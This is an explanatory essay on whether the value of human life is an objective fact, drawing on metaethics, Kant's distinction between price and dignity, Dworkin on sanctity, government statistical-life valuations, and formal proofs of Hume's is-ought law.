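# Is the value of human life an objective fact or a value judgment that logic cannot settle?

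## What the question asks and what the possible answers are

People who agree that every human being matters for their own sake, and not only for their use to others, can still disagree about what kind of claim that is. Their disagreement belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them. For example, two nurses, Ana and Ben, would both work through the night to save a stranger, and neither could forgive a colleague who let a patient die to free a bed. They hold different views about the value of human life, though their behavior might never show who holds which. Ana thinks it is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone recognizing it, just as the Earth went round the Sun before anyone knew it did. Ben thinks there is no such fact. He thinks human beings care about one another and have built rules around that caring, and he is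 fully committed to those rules.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

Treating the value of human life as either an objective fact or a value judgment that logic cannot settle mixes up four properties that a claim can have. A claim is universal if it applies to every person and place. It is objective if it is true independently of what anyone believes, wants or approves of. It is agreed if everyone accepts it, and provable if someone could reach it by valid steps from premises that do not already take it for granted.

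A claim can be objective even if nobody can prove it. The number of ravens in Italy on the day Julius Caesar died was either odd or even, whatever anyone believes, but nobody will ever prove which. A claim can also be provable without everyone accepting it. There is a short proof that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1, but many people who have seen the proof still don't believe the result.

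It is just as common for people to agree about something that isn't objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that. Its value of $1,000, however, depends on us, because if everyone thought it worth less, it would be worth less. Chess is a purer case. Players everywhere agree that bishops move diagonally, and a beginner who doubts it can check the rulebook, but the rule is only a custom, and bishops would move differently if all the players adopted another one.

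People probably confuse "universal" and "objective" more than any other pair of these terms. Someone who says that slavery is wrong usually means the claim to apply even to slaveholders who denied it, so the claim is universal even though not everyone agrees with it. But a universal claim need not be objective. If a world parliament passed a law, the law would apply to everybody, but it would be law only because the parliament had passed it. *Moral Anti-Realism* also gives an example of the reverse case. A believer in castes might hold that different duties bind different castes, and that this is simply how the universe is. He thinks these duties are objective, though they are not universal. Many studies designed to measure whether ordinary people think morality is objective seem to have measured whether they think it is the same for everyone.

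### Claims within morality and claims about it

Ana and Ben agree on a moral claim but disagree on a claim about morality. Philosophers call these first-order and second-order claims. People can agree at one level and disagree at the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out that John Stuart Mill, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare all accepted some form of utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best results, but disagreed radically about what a moral judgment is. J. L. Mackie opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) with an attack on objective values and spent the rest of the book working out a substantive moral theory.

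Philosophers dispute how clean the separation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes metaethics as an attempt to step back from particular moral debates and examine what all the parties assume, but it doubts that anyone can leave every moral assumption behind. Matthew Kramer, a defender of objective ethics, thinks that most of the reasons for insisting on its objectivity are themselves ethical. If he is right, Ana's disagreement with Ben is partly a moral one after all.

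A second distinction is between descriptive claims, which are about how things are, and evaluative claims, which are about what is good, bad, right or required. "Is round" and "is a badger" are descriptive predicates, while "is good" and "is virtuous" are evaluative. (Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is between words. They think people evaluate by what they do in uttering a whole sentence, so that "she's a surgeon" can be praise.) A descriptive sentence and an evaluative one can look almost the same. "Human beings value human life" is descriptive, and a survey could show it to be false. "Human life is valuable" is evaluative, and an opinion survey could only measure whether people believe it. The difference matters because of Hume's law, the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail an evaluative conclusion.

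The two kinds of claim are still connected. Supervenience is the principle that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, if a bank manager did wrong in embezzling a client's money, then a second embezzlement exactly like it, including the sum and the consequences, could not have been right. Anyone who thinks one person's life precious and another's worthless therefore has to accept that the two people differ in some other way. Supervenience does not determine which differences count, so it does not rule out even hair colour.

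### The Euthyphro test

Objectivity is the hardest of the four properties to define, but philosophers have an old test for it. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. The parallel question here is whether we value human beings because they have value, or whether they have value because we value them. Only the first answer makes their value objective.

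Rae Langton, in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, uses the pronouncements of people in authority to illustrate the difference between reporting a fact and creating one. A jury that returns "Guilty" is trying to report what the defendant did, and it can be wrong. A judge who then hands down twenty years may be cruel or careless, but cannot be mistaken about the length of the sentence, because pronouncing it makes it so. An umpire who shouts "Out!" after watching the ball is like the jury, while a boss who says "Out!" to an employee is like the judge. One baseball umpire famously insisted that nobody was out until he called it. Langton answers that his call may settle what counts for the purposes of the game without settling what happened on the field.

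Ana takes "human life is precious" as a claim about a fact, which is true or false whatever people decide. Ben thinks it is closer to a decision that humanity makes collectively, so human life is precious because people judge it to be.

The standard is strict. Truth is not enough to meet it, since it is true that the convict's sentence is twenty years. Agreement is not enough either, though Langton shows how it can pass for objectivity. People who are asked why they love the good answer that it is good, which sounds like the umpire's answer. But if they then say that it is good because we all love it, its value is not objective. Value that came from a god's command would also fail, although it would be independent of every human wish, and Langton allows that many people would find it objective enough.

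The case of a person who values nothing shows most clearly why the test matters. Maria von Herbert, a young reader of Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, wrote to him in 1791 in grief over a love affair, and again in 1793, by which time nothing attracted her and she felt "superfluous, unnecessary". If human beings get their value by valuing themselves, it is hard to say what value she had when she wrote the second letter. If instead people ought to value themselves because they already have value, she had the same value as anyone else but no longer recognized it.

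For a truth about value to be objective in the full sense, "independent of what anyone thinks" has to mean independent of all the attitudes people have or would have on reflection. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, notes that independence from the judgment someone happens to make now is not enough, because a philosopher who thinks all value comes from our attitudes can accept that much. Such a philosopher can hold that what is true for a person depends on what she would judge after testing all her values against one another, so a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment can be wrong by a standard his own attitudes set. An objective truth about value can still depend on minds in some ways. Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued different things. But given what he did value, the realist thinks he was depraved whatever stance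 he or anyone else took on the matter.

Some philosophers think the test has more than two possible results. Kenneth Walden, in *The Euthyphro Dilemma* (2015), thinks that people want morality to be rooted in human life and also to be more than their current opinions. Each of the two answers seems to satisfy only one of these wishes. He therefore treats a value as the outcome of a process of reasoning that never finishes, so that it always goes beyond anyone's present attitudes but does not exist apart from the reasoning. Street also places the right answer between the two, but she thinks that valuing came first and that nothing was valuable before there was life.

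### Five positions and one question

Asking whether human life would still be precious if nobody thought so makes it easier to tell the main positions in metaethics apart. If nobody did, everyone, including the people who suffer as a result, would value human beings only for their use to others.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are objectively true. Those who think the value of human life is one of these truths answer yes, and think that everybody in the imagined world is mistaken, as everybody could be about what a diamond consists of. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state objective moral facts, and that no such facts exist, so all such claims are untrue. They answer no, and add that human life is not precious now either, in the sense that people intend, however much they care about it. Expressivists hold that people use moral sentences to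 express attitudes or commitments, not to describe facts. Many of them can still answer yes, because they take the question as a moral one, and in answering yes they condemn the indifference of the people in that world. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. They answer that life there would be precious by our standards but not by theirs, and that no further standard decides between the two. Constructivists hold that moral truths are what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things and reasons about what to do. They can answer yes if the people in that world would recognize the value of human life by reasoning properly from their own standpoint, but they would not say the same of a universe that had never contained anyone who valued anything.

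Two of these groups, the realists and the expressivists, say yes but mean different things by it. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of expressivism, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone, which is neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn has tried to show that an expressivist can still talk much as realists do, a project he named quasi-realism. His *An Ethical Dialogue* has a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist as speakers. Asking people who say yes what makes that answer correct can help show which view they hold.

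Authors also define these labels differently. *Moral Realism* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a realist as someone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Some accounts also require that those facts be independent of human thought. A relativist, who denies that one set of moral truths holds for everybody, could meet the looser definition. The man who believed in castes was a realist and also a relativist about duties. The relativists in the imagined-world case are the more usual sort, who think that people's standards make moral claims true.

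Philosophers agree least about how to classify constructivism. John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, offered it as an alternative to both realism and its denial. Many later writers treat it as a form of anti-realism, while Christine Korsgaard calls her own version "procedural realism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that, for Korsgaard, moral questions have correct answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas for the realists she opposes, the procedures are correct because they lead to truths that were already there.

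### Why the two halves of the question are compatible

A person can consistently believe that the value of human life is a universal fact and also a value judgment that logic cannot settle, though people often speak as though they had to choose. Calling it a universal fact means that the claim is true and applies to everyone, which leaves open what kind of claim it is and whether anyone can prove it. Someone can grant that "human life is precious" is an evaluative claim and that they have no proof of it from neutral premises, and still think it true of every human being who has ever lived. G. E. Moore held a similar view. He thought that claims about what is good report facts, and also that no definition of "good" in natural terms, such as "pleasant" or "desired", is correct.

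The question is confusing partly because "value judgment" can mean either a judgment about value or a judgment that merely reports the speaker's preferences. Everyone can accept that the claim about human life is a value judgment in the first sense. The dispute is over whether it is also one in the second sense, and the lack of a proof does not settle that. We have no proof of how many ravens live in Italy either, but their number is not a matter of taste.

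Objectivity may even make certainty harder to reach. If a fact does not depend on what we think, we could all be mistaken about it, so a realist who also wants a guarantee of moral knowledge has to argue for that guarantee separately. A constructivist might take the opposite combination of views from Ana's, holding that logic does settle the value of human life, because that value follows by strict reasoning from commitments every agent already has, but that it would not have been a fact in a universe without agents.

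## What it means to say that human life is precious

The sentence "human life is precious" can express at least five claims. The weakest is that people do value human lives. A slightly stronger claim is that a person's life is good for the person living it. The two nurses, Ana and Ben, agree on a stronger claim, that each person matters for their own sake, so other people have reason to care about a stranger who is of no use to them. Some people add that everyone matters equally. The most demanding claim is that a person's worth has no price, so nothing could make up for losing a person the way a new cup makes up for a broken one.

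A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A kidnapper may value his hostages' lives only for the ransom. A tyrant can admit that life is good for his prisoners without seeing any reason to care. An aristocrat may think that his servants matter for their own sake but matter less than he does, and someone who thinks that everyone matters equally might still believe that a large enough payment could make up for a death. Equality is a weak claim on its own, since people would also matter equally if none of them mattered at all.

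It is especially easy to move from "good for the person living it" to "matters" without noticing. Joseph Popper-Lynkeus, a nineteenth-century Austrian philosopher, thought that the death of any human being, except a murderer or a suicide, was a more important event than all the achievements of art and science combined. He told anyone who found this exaggerated to imagine that the person was himself or the one he loved best. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), replies that although my life may matter more to me than anything else, it does not follow that it matters more than anything else.

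Ana and Ben agree that people value human lives. Philosophers dispute whether something can be good for a person who doesn't want it, but settling that would not show that anyone else has reason to care about her. The dispute about objectivity is mainly about the claim that each person matters for their own sake. It also arises over whether lives are equal in value and whether they are priceless, and the answers may differ. Someone could think it is a fact that everyone matters, but that equality is a convention we adopt because we don't trust anyone to rank people.

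### How a thing has value and how people value it

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the usual definition of intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", treating the two phrases as equivalent. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates them. A thing has intrinsic value if it has that value in itself, and extrinsic value if it gets it from some other source. Separately, we can value a thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means to something else. "Intrinsic" and "instrumental" are therefore not opposites, although people often use them that way. Earlier philosophers mostly saw no need to separate the two distinctions because, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), they assumed that valuing something for its own sake is the same as valuing it for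 the properties it has in itself.

Langton accepts Korsgaard's separation between the ways things have value and the ways people value them, but she adds a category to each side. First, people can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it as a means. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake or as a tool, even if it does sometimes remind him of his wife. Second, being useful is one of the ways a thing can have value, as well as one of the ways people value things. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do. With these additions, value and valuing can each be intrinsic or extrinsic, and instrumental is one kind of extrinsic.

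The way someone values a thing can differ from the value it has. Money has only instrumental value, but a miser values it for its own sake. A painting may have extrinsic value because Picasso painted it, while its philistine owner values it only as a way to impress his friends. A child loves a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. The case closest to this report's subject is a schemer who treats a person as a mere means to his plans, although she has value in herself.

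If these descriptions are right, the fact that people value human life for its own sake doesn't by itself show that it is valuable, since misers value money for its own sake too. Nor is the schemer's contempt evidence that his victim lacks value. But the examples don't settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because Ben can agree that the miser is foolish and the schemer wicked. An expressivist will add that anyone who says so is expressing an attitude toward them.

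Langton rejects G. E. Moore's view that intrinsic value must be objective. Suppose that human beings confer value on themselves, as Korsgaard came to believe. A person alone in the universe could still do this, so her value would depend on nothing outside her and would be intrinsic. But she would have it because she valued herself, so it would fail the Euthyphro test. Value can also be objective without being intrinsic, because something can get its value from an outside source and still have it whatever anyone thinks. Proving that human life has intrinsic value would therefore not be enough to prove Ana right.

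### Value that grows with quantity and value that does not

People who say that life is precious rarely mean that there should be as much of it as possible. Dworkin points out that we value knowledge incrementally, so that the more we have the better, but that we don't value great paintings that way. He doesn't wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would be appalled if someone deliberately destroyed even one of them. Dworkin calls things that we value as we value great paintings "sacred", a word he uses without assuming any belief in God. Human life is sacred in his sense because, although it isn't important that there be more people, it is very important that a life go well once it has begun.

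Dworkin traces this attitude to respect for what has gone into a life. Nature, or God, produces a living organism, and parents, a culture and eventually the person herself make a particular life out of it. The Greeks called biological life *zoe* and the life that a biography describes *bios*. He warns against taking the comparison with art literally, because we should not value people for their beauty or originality.

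On Dworkin's account, people regret a death because it frustrates what someone has already put into a life, not because of the number of years lost. Most people think the death of an adolescent is worse than the death of an infant, although the infant loses more years. Counting lost years would also make contraception a loss of the same kind as a death. An adolescent has plans and attachments that death cuts short, while an infant has hardly begun to form any. Dworkin thinks a graph of how tragic people find death at each age would rise from birth to late childhood or early adolescence, stay flat until at least early middle age, and then fall.

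Dworkin separates this ranking of deaths from any ranking of people, so it is compatible with everyone mattering equally. Most of us think the murder of a depressed, disabled and unsociable man of eighty is as terrible a crime as the murder of anyone younger or happier, even if we think the younger person's death is the greater waste.

In his 1994 review of the book for the London Review of Books, Jeremy Waldron complains that Dworkin never explains why some values are sacred in this sense and others are not. Waldron suggests that paintings are sacred presumably because each one is a unique achievement. But if we treasure each human being as a particular individual, and not as a contribution to a total, we are already close to treating each one as having rights. Dworkin wanted to keep sacredness and rights apart, because he argued that the quarrel over abortion is about the sacredness of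 life and not about whether a fetus has rights. Eric Rakowski, in his review *The Sanctity of Human Life*, also doubts that comparisons with art and natural species help much. He thinks that most people who find abortion troubling believe they owe the fetus some of the respect they would owe the person it could become. Both objections suggest that people care more about the individual than about the creative effort that went into one.

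### Whether the life or the person is precious

"Human life is precious" is a claim about the value of the life, while Ana and Ben agree on a claim about the value of the human being. *An Investigation on the Moral Value of Life* (Vasileiou, 2013) reports that the philosopher James Rachels thought being alive matters only because it allows someone to have a life. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes being valuable for its own sake from being the thing we are ultimately concerned about. A friend's happiness, for example, is worth having for its own sake, but we want it for the sake of the friend. In the same way, a life could be valuable because of the person whose life it is. Three kinds of case help to separate the two views.

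A patient in a permanent vegetative state may breathe without help, but doctors expect no recovery of awareness. If biological life is what is precious, his life has lost none of its value, and allowing him to die destroys all of it. If Rachels is right, the life that mattered was the one he led, and it is over. Vasileiou notes that people often think such a patient's life deserves respect even though it no longer benefits him, which may seem to count against Rachels. But on a view between these two, the patient may still matter for his own sake although more time alive is no longer good for him. We could then respect him by handling his body with care and doing what he would have wanted.

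The views also differ on how to understand a wish to die. Maria von Herbert, a young woman in despair, wrote to Kant that she wanted only to shorten a life she found pointless. Govert den Hartogh, in *The values of life* (1997), distinguishes what a person desires or enjoys from what objectively contributes to her well-being. Von Herbert's life had lost its value to her in the first sense, but perhaps not in the second. Either way, she still mattered, and a friend who sat up with her would have done so for her sake, whether or not she saw any point in living. If only the life has value, her wish is a mistake about its worth. If she is the one who matters, then respecting her judgment and protecting her both matter, and the two can conflict.

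In one of Dworkin's cases, valuing what people make of their lives conflicts with valuing their vitality. When Margo was well, she signed a document asking that, if she ever developed Alzheimer's disease, her doctors end her life painlessly or at least not treat any other fatal illness. She now has severe dementia but seems content, humming and rocking in her chair. Then she catches pneumonia. Someone who values what people make of their lives will probably follow the document, while someone who values vitality will see letting her die as a terrible affront. Saying that the person is what matters does not settle the case, because it isn't clear that Margo is still the same person. Rakowski argues that if none of her memory and purposes survive, the woman who signed may have been a different person from the patient, with no more authority over her than a stranger has. Waldron thinks that the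 nurses and the community cannot simply defer to Margo's own view of life's value, since they now have to decide how to honor that value.

The view that persons are the bearers of value is easiest to defend in the case of creating new people. If life were precious in the way that knowledge is, a couple who stopped at two children would be depriving the world of something precious. Few people believe this. Dworkin explains that nobody has yet put anything into a life that never starts. A simpler explanation is that nobody loses by it. In *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025), from a book she is writing, Korsgaard defends the thesis that whatever is good must be good for someone, which would support the simpler explanation. Some utilitarians, however, think that an additional happy person makes the world better. If they are right, we have a reason to create people that does not depend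 on anyone who already exists.

The claim that persons are precious fits these cases better than the claim that biological life is precious. But it leaves open who counts as a person and when a person begins or ends, which is usually what people disagree about when they disagree about embryos.

### Price and dignity

The strongest of the five claims comes from Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), which divides things that have worth into those with a price and those with a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, while something with dignity has no equivalent. If a removal company breaks a woman's chair, it can pay for another, and she may have no complaint left. If it runs over her son, it may owe her money, but neither the money nor another son would replace him.

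Kant's claim that people have no price means that nothing can replace a person, not that a person has an infinitely high price. The Vatican's 2024 declaration *Dignitas infinita* attributes "an infinite dignity" to every human person, which is harmless as a way of saying that nothing can cancel a person's worth. Taken as arithmetic, it would make saving two people no better than saving one, because two infinite values add up to no more than one. It would also make driving to a party unjustifiable, because even a tiny risk of death would outweigh any ordinary benefit. Someone who accepts Kant's claim can agree that we should save two people rather than one, because each of them gives us a reason to act, without thinking of the two as a larger quantity of value.

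A person cannot earn or lose dignity in this sense, or have more of it than someone else. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens by recognizing the "inherent dignity" of everyone, and the word has been central to Catholic ethics since about 1940. Several philosophers and scientists think the concept adds nothing, and James Franklin collects their complaints in *The Dignity/Worth of Persons* (2024). The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in "Dignity is a useless concept" (2003) that appeals to dignity are either vague versions of more precise ideas or slogans. The psychologist Steven Pinker called the notion "squishy" and thought that the principle of autonomy, which protects people's right to run their own lives, made it unnecessary. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that writers often use the word in place of an argument. Some Catholics agree. Alasdair MacIntyre gave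 a lecture in 2021 called "Human dignity: a puzzling and possibly dangerous idea?", and Edward Feser wrote that shouting "human dignity!" does nothing to justify a position on abortion or euthanasia.

Franklin agrees that people who rely on the word seldom explain it, and that it will not resolve disputes about euthanasia, but he thinks it explains why there is anything to dispute. In his view, killing in self-defense is a hard question because both people have worth, and it would be easy if the attacker had none. He also thinks Pinker himself relies on the idea, despite rejecting it. Pinker wrote that because all human beings have the same minimum capacity to suffer, prosper, reason and choose, nobody has a right to interfere with another's life, body or freedom. Franklin thinks Pinker is assuming that having such capacities gives a being moral standing, which is what Franklin means by "worth".

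A critic might suggest dropping the word "dignity" and speaking only of the capacities. We would still need a way to say that what happens to a being matters, because "this being can suffer and reason" only describes it. Autonomy can't explain by itself why a being matters, since newborn babies have no autonomy to violate and most people think they matter. Macklin could reply that "respect for persons" covers babies too, but then she and Franklin would differ mainly over a word, and Franklin himself prefers "worth". The critics do show that using the word "dignity" seldom advances an argument about euthanasia.

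Kant's idea in particular is not empty, because some people reject it, such as those who think that a great scientist is worth more than a beggar or that a murderer has forfeited his worth. The charge of emptiness also differs from the error theorist's complaint, since an error theorist can think that "dignity" has a clear meaning but that nothing has dignity.

### The value of a statistical life

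Governments put a dollar figure on what they call the value of a statistical life, which might seem to contradict Kant. Officials use it to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the risk fell by that much for all of them, we would expect one fewer death in the group. Together they would pay $10 million, so that is the value of a statistical life. In general, the value is the average payment divided by the reduction in risk.

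Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay, but they more often look at wages. Of the 26 studies behind the EPA's standard figure, 21 compared wages and risks, and five used surveys. Douglas Kysar describes the wage method in *As the VSL Turns* (2011). Researchers take large data sets on jobs and their dangers and control for education, type of work, region and so on. The remaining difference in pay is what workers get for accepting the risk. If one of two otherwise similar jobs carries an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, the calculation again comes to $10 million.

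The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or about $142 per person for avoiding a 1-in-100,000 risk. Suppose new highway barriers would lower the yearly risk by that much for a million drivers. Officials would expect ten fewer deaths a year and count the benefit as $142 million. The barriers would pass a cost-benefit test if they cost $100 million a year, but not if they cost $200 million.

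The $14.2 million figure does not measure what a person is worth. The EPA explains that it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A driver who wouldn't spend more than $142 to remove a tiny risk has not agreed to die for $14.2 million, and most people would not agree to die for any amount. The agency has proposed calling the figure the "value of mortality risk reduction", because the usual name makes it sound like a choice between a person's money and their life.

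The value of a statistical life also varies for reasons unrelated to anyone's worth. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has gone up by 56 percent because prices and real incomes have risen. The figure depends heavily on income, since richer people can pay more for safety. A World Bank paper on road safety (2025) proposes one formula for poorer countries and another for richer ones. A country with an income of $42,087 a head gets a value of about $3.2 million, one with $5,726 gets about $404,000, and by the same formula one with $1,000 would get roughly $50,000. People can use these numbers without believing that a person born in the poorest of these countries is worth a sixty-fourth as much as one born in the richest. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, in an abstract included in Solum's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), estimates a value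 of $600,000 to $800,000 for each year of life and finds that it changes as people get older.

The value of a statistical life, like the price of a diamond, fails the Euthyphro test because it would be lower if people cared less about safety. It therefore corresponds to the weakest of the five claims, that people value human lives. More exactly, it measures how much people will give up to make their own lives a little safer.

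Someone who agrees with Kant can still object to how governments use the value of a statistical life. A driver who accepts a small risk to see a friend gets the benefit herself, but when officials reject the $200 million barriers, they expect about ten people to die each year, and the money saved may go to others. The EPA acknowledges that comparing total benefits with total costs leaves out who gains and who loses. Kysar objects that technical language hides moral decisions of this kind. A defender can answer that every budget limits spending on safety, and that officials treat people more equally if they apply one figure to everyone. The EPA's guidance uses a single value regardless of the age or income of the people at risk.

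Refusing to put a figure on human life can also be dangerous. Feldscher reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (2026) that in January 2026 the agency ended its long-standing practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. Mary Rice, a pulmonologist at Harvard, worries about the effect on people's health. If officials keep counting the costs to industry in dollars but put no number on the deaths, the deaths may in practice carry no weight in the decision, even if nobody involved thinks the people who die are worth any less.

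## Why descriptive facts alone cannot prove that human life is valuable

Suppose the two nurses, Ana and Ben, have a colleague named Otto who does not care whether their patient Ruth lives. Ana tries to prove to him that he should, arguing that Ruth is a conscious human being who wants to live, so her life is precious. Otto agrees that Ruth is a conscious human being who wants to live, but he still doesn't think her life is precious. Ana can call him callous, but he hasn't contradicted himself.

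Ana can make her argument valid by adding the premise that the life of every conscious human being who wants to live is precious. But this premise is evaluative, and it is what Otto doubts. She could support it with more facts, for example that dying patients suffer, or that societies do better when their members protect one another. Otto can then ask why suffering matters, or why it is good for a society to do well, and any answer that gets Ana to her conclusion will contain another evaluative premise.

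The Scottish philosopher David Hume drew attention to this kind of gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Every moral system he had come across began with claims about what is the case, such as that God exists, and then moved without notice to claims about what ought to be. Deducing the second kind of claim from the first seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". In the closing sentences of the passage, which Lee reproduces in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, Hume predicts that a little attention to this step would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". He did not prove the thesis we now call Hume's law, which is false as people usually state it.

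### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published what looked like a refutation of Hume's law by pure logic. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's 2023 book of the same name, reduces it to two short arguments. The first has one premise:

- Tea is a common drink in England.
- Therefore, either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

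This is valid, because an "either … or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. The second argument has two premises:

- Tea is not a common drink in England.
- Either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The second argument is also valid, because if the first half of a true "either … or" sentence is false, the second half must be true. If the "either … or" sentence is a moral claim, the first argument draws a moral conclusion from a descriptive premise. If it isn't, the second argument draws a moral conclusion from two premises that are not moral. Hume's law seems to fail either way.

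Ana couldn't use this trick on Otto. From "Ruth is conscious" she can derive "either Ruth is conscious or Ruth's life is precious", but she can get from there to "Ruth's life is precious" only if Ruth is not conscious. Still, Prior's arguments are valid, so anyone who thinks Hume was right has to say more exactly what facts cannot prove.

The philosopher Charles Pigden proposed one repair in 1989, which he summarizes in *Hume on Is and Ought*. He proved that if a word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. (The rule does not cover logical words such as "not" and "every".) In Prior's first argument, we could replace "ought to be shot" with "is a hedgehog" and the conclusion would still follow, so the moral words play no part in why it follows. Prior's second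 argument already has moral words in a premise, so it does not get a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises.

Ana's original argument fails Pigden's test. The word "precious" does not appear in her premises, so if they logically implied that Ruth's life is precious, they would also imply that it is green. Adding more facts about Ruth's brain, feelings or family would make no difference, as long as none of them mentioned preciousness. The only exception would be contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows.

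Pigden has to assume that "ought" is not a logical word. Many logicians study deontic logics, which have rules for "ought", such as the rule that whatever ought to be the case is permissible. In such a system, "if Ruth ought to live, then it is permissible for her to live" follows from any premise, but the inference may become invalid if we replace its moral words with others. Pigden answers that these systems are not logic in the strict sense.

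Gerhard Schurz allows that facts might entail a conclusion containing "ought". But in a proof published in 1997, he showed that if "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace whatever stands inside the "ought" and the argument will still be valid. Pigden explains that if some facts entailed a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they would also entail the same conclusion about smiting the godly. By the same reasoning, facts that entailed "we ought to protect Ruth" would also entail "we ought to kill Ruth", so they could not guide anyone. Schurz's proof covers only logics that have no principle connecting what ought to be with what is or could be, and some people think there are such principles.

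### Russell's theorem

Russell's own proof allows for principles of that kind. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell uses models made up of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A model specifies what happens in each of its worlds, which world is actual, and which worlds are ideal (she calls them "superb"). "It ought to be that Ruth lives" is true in a model if Ruth lives in every ideal world. If we change only which worlds count as ideal, we change the moral standards but none of the facts.

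Russell uses these changes to define descriptive and normative sentences. A sentence is descriptive if changing the ideal worlds can never turn it from true to false, and normative if such a change does so in at least one model. She doesn't need a list of moral words, because the definitions depend on when a sentence is true. "Either Ruth ought to live or it is not the case that she ought to live" counts as descriptive even though it contains "ought", since it is true whatever the standards are.

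A model with two worlds shows what is wrong with Ana's argument. In both worlds, Ruth arrives at the hospital conscious and wanting to live. In world 1 she recovers, and in world 2 she dies. At least one world has to be ideal, so either only world 1 is ideal, only world 2 is, or both are.

| Ideal worlds | "Ruth is conscious and wants to live" | "Ruth ought to live" | "It is not the case that Ruth ought to live" |
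|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 only | true | true | false |
| World 2 only | true | false | true |
| Both | true | false | true |

In the second row, Ana's premise is true and "Ruth ought to live" is false, so the premise does not entail that Ruth ought to live. Someone whose ideal world is world 2 has hideous standards but has made no mistake in logic. Ana concluded that Ruth's life is precious, which is not an "ought" sentence. But if treating Ruth costs nothing and harms nobody, calling her life precious implies that she ought to live. Adding these facts about treatment to the table would not change the other columns, so the facts still would not entail that Ruth ought to live. They therefore do not entail that her life is precious either.

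The last column shows that Otto, like Ana, can't prove his conclusion from the facts. In the first row, the same facts are true, but his conclusion that it doesn't matter whether Ruth lives is false. People sometimes argue that human beings have no value because they are only arrangements of atoms, but that argument also needs the evaluative premise that nothing made only of atoms has value.

Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless the conclusion stays true in every model that we can reach from a model of the premises by changing only which worlds are ideal. To prove this, suppose that the exception does not apply. Then we can take some model in which the premises are true and change only which worlds are ideal to get a second model in which the conclusion is false. The premises are still true in the second model because they are descriptive,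 so they do not entail the conclusion.

The exception covers Prior's first argument. If tea is a common drink in England, the "either … or" sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal. The fault in his second argument is that its premises, taken together, are normative. If they are true only because New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, we can make one of them false by counting a world in which New Zealanders survive as ideal.

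The exception also covers "ought implies can". In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that if we ought to do only what we can do, then facts about what is impossible entail something about our duties. If nobody can save Ruth, it isn't true that anybody ought to. Russell accepts that this is valid, because if there is no possible world in which Ruth lives, no choice of ideal worlds can include one. She compares it with getting a conclusion about "me" from a premise that doesn't mention me. That is usually impossible, but "everyone is mortal" does entail "I am mortal", because "everyone" covers anybody "I" could refer to.

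The exception rules out any counterexample to the theorem, but it doesn't make the theorem empty. The exception applies to every valid argument with descriptive premises, because such premises stay true when standards change, and so must any conclusion that follows from them. A normative conclusion can therefore follow from facts alone only if, given those facts, it is true by every standard, including the most monstrous. "Ruth ought to live" does not meet this condition as long as it is possible for her to die.

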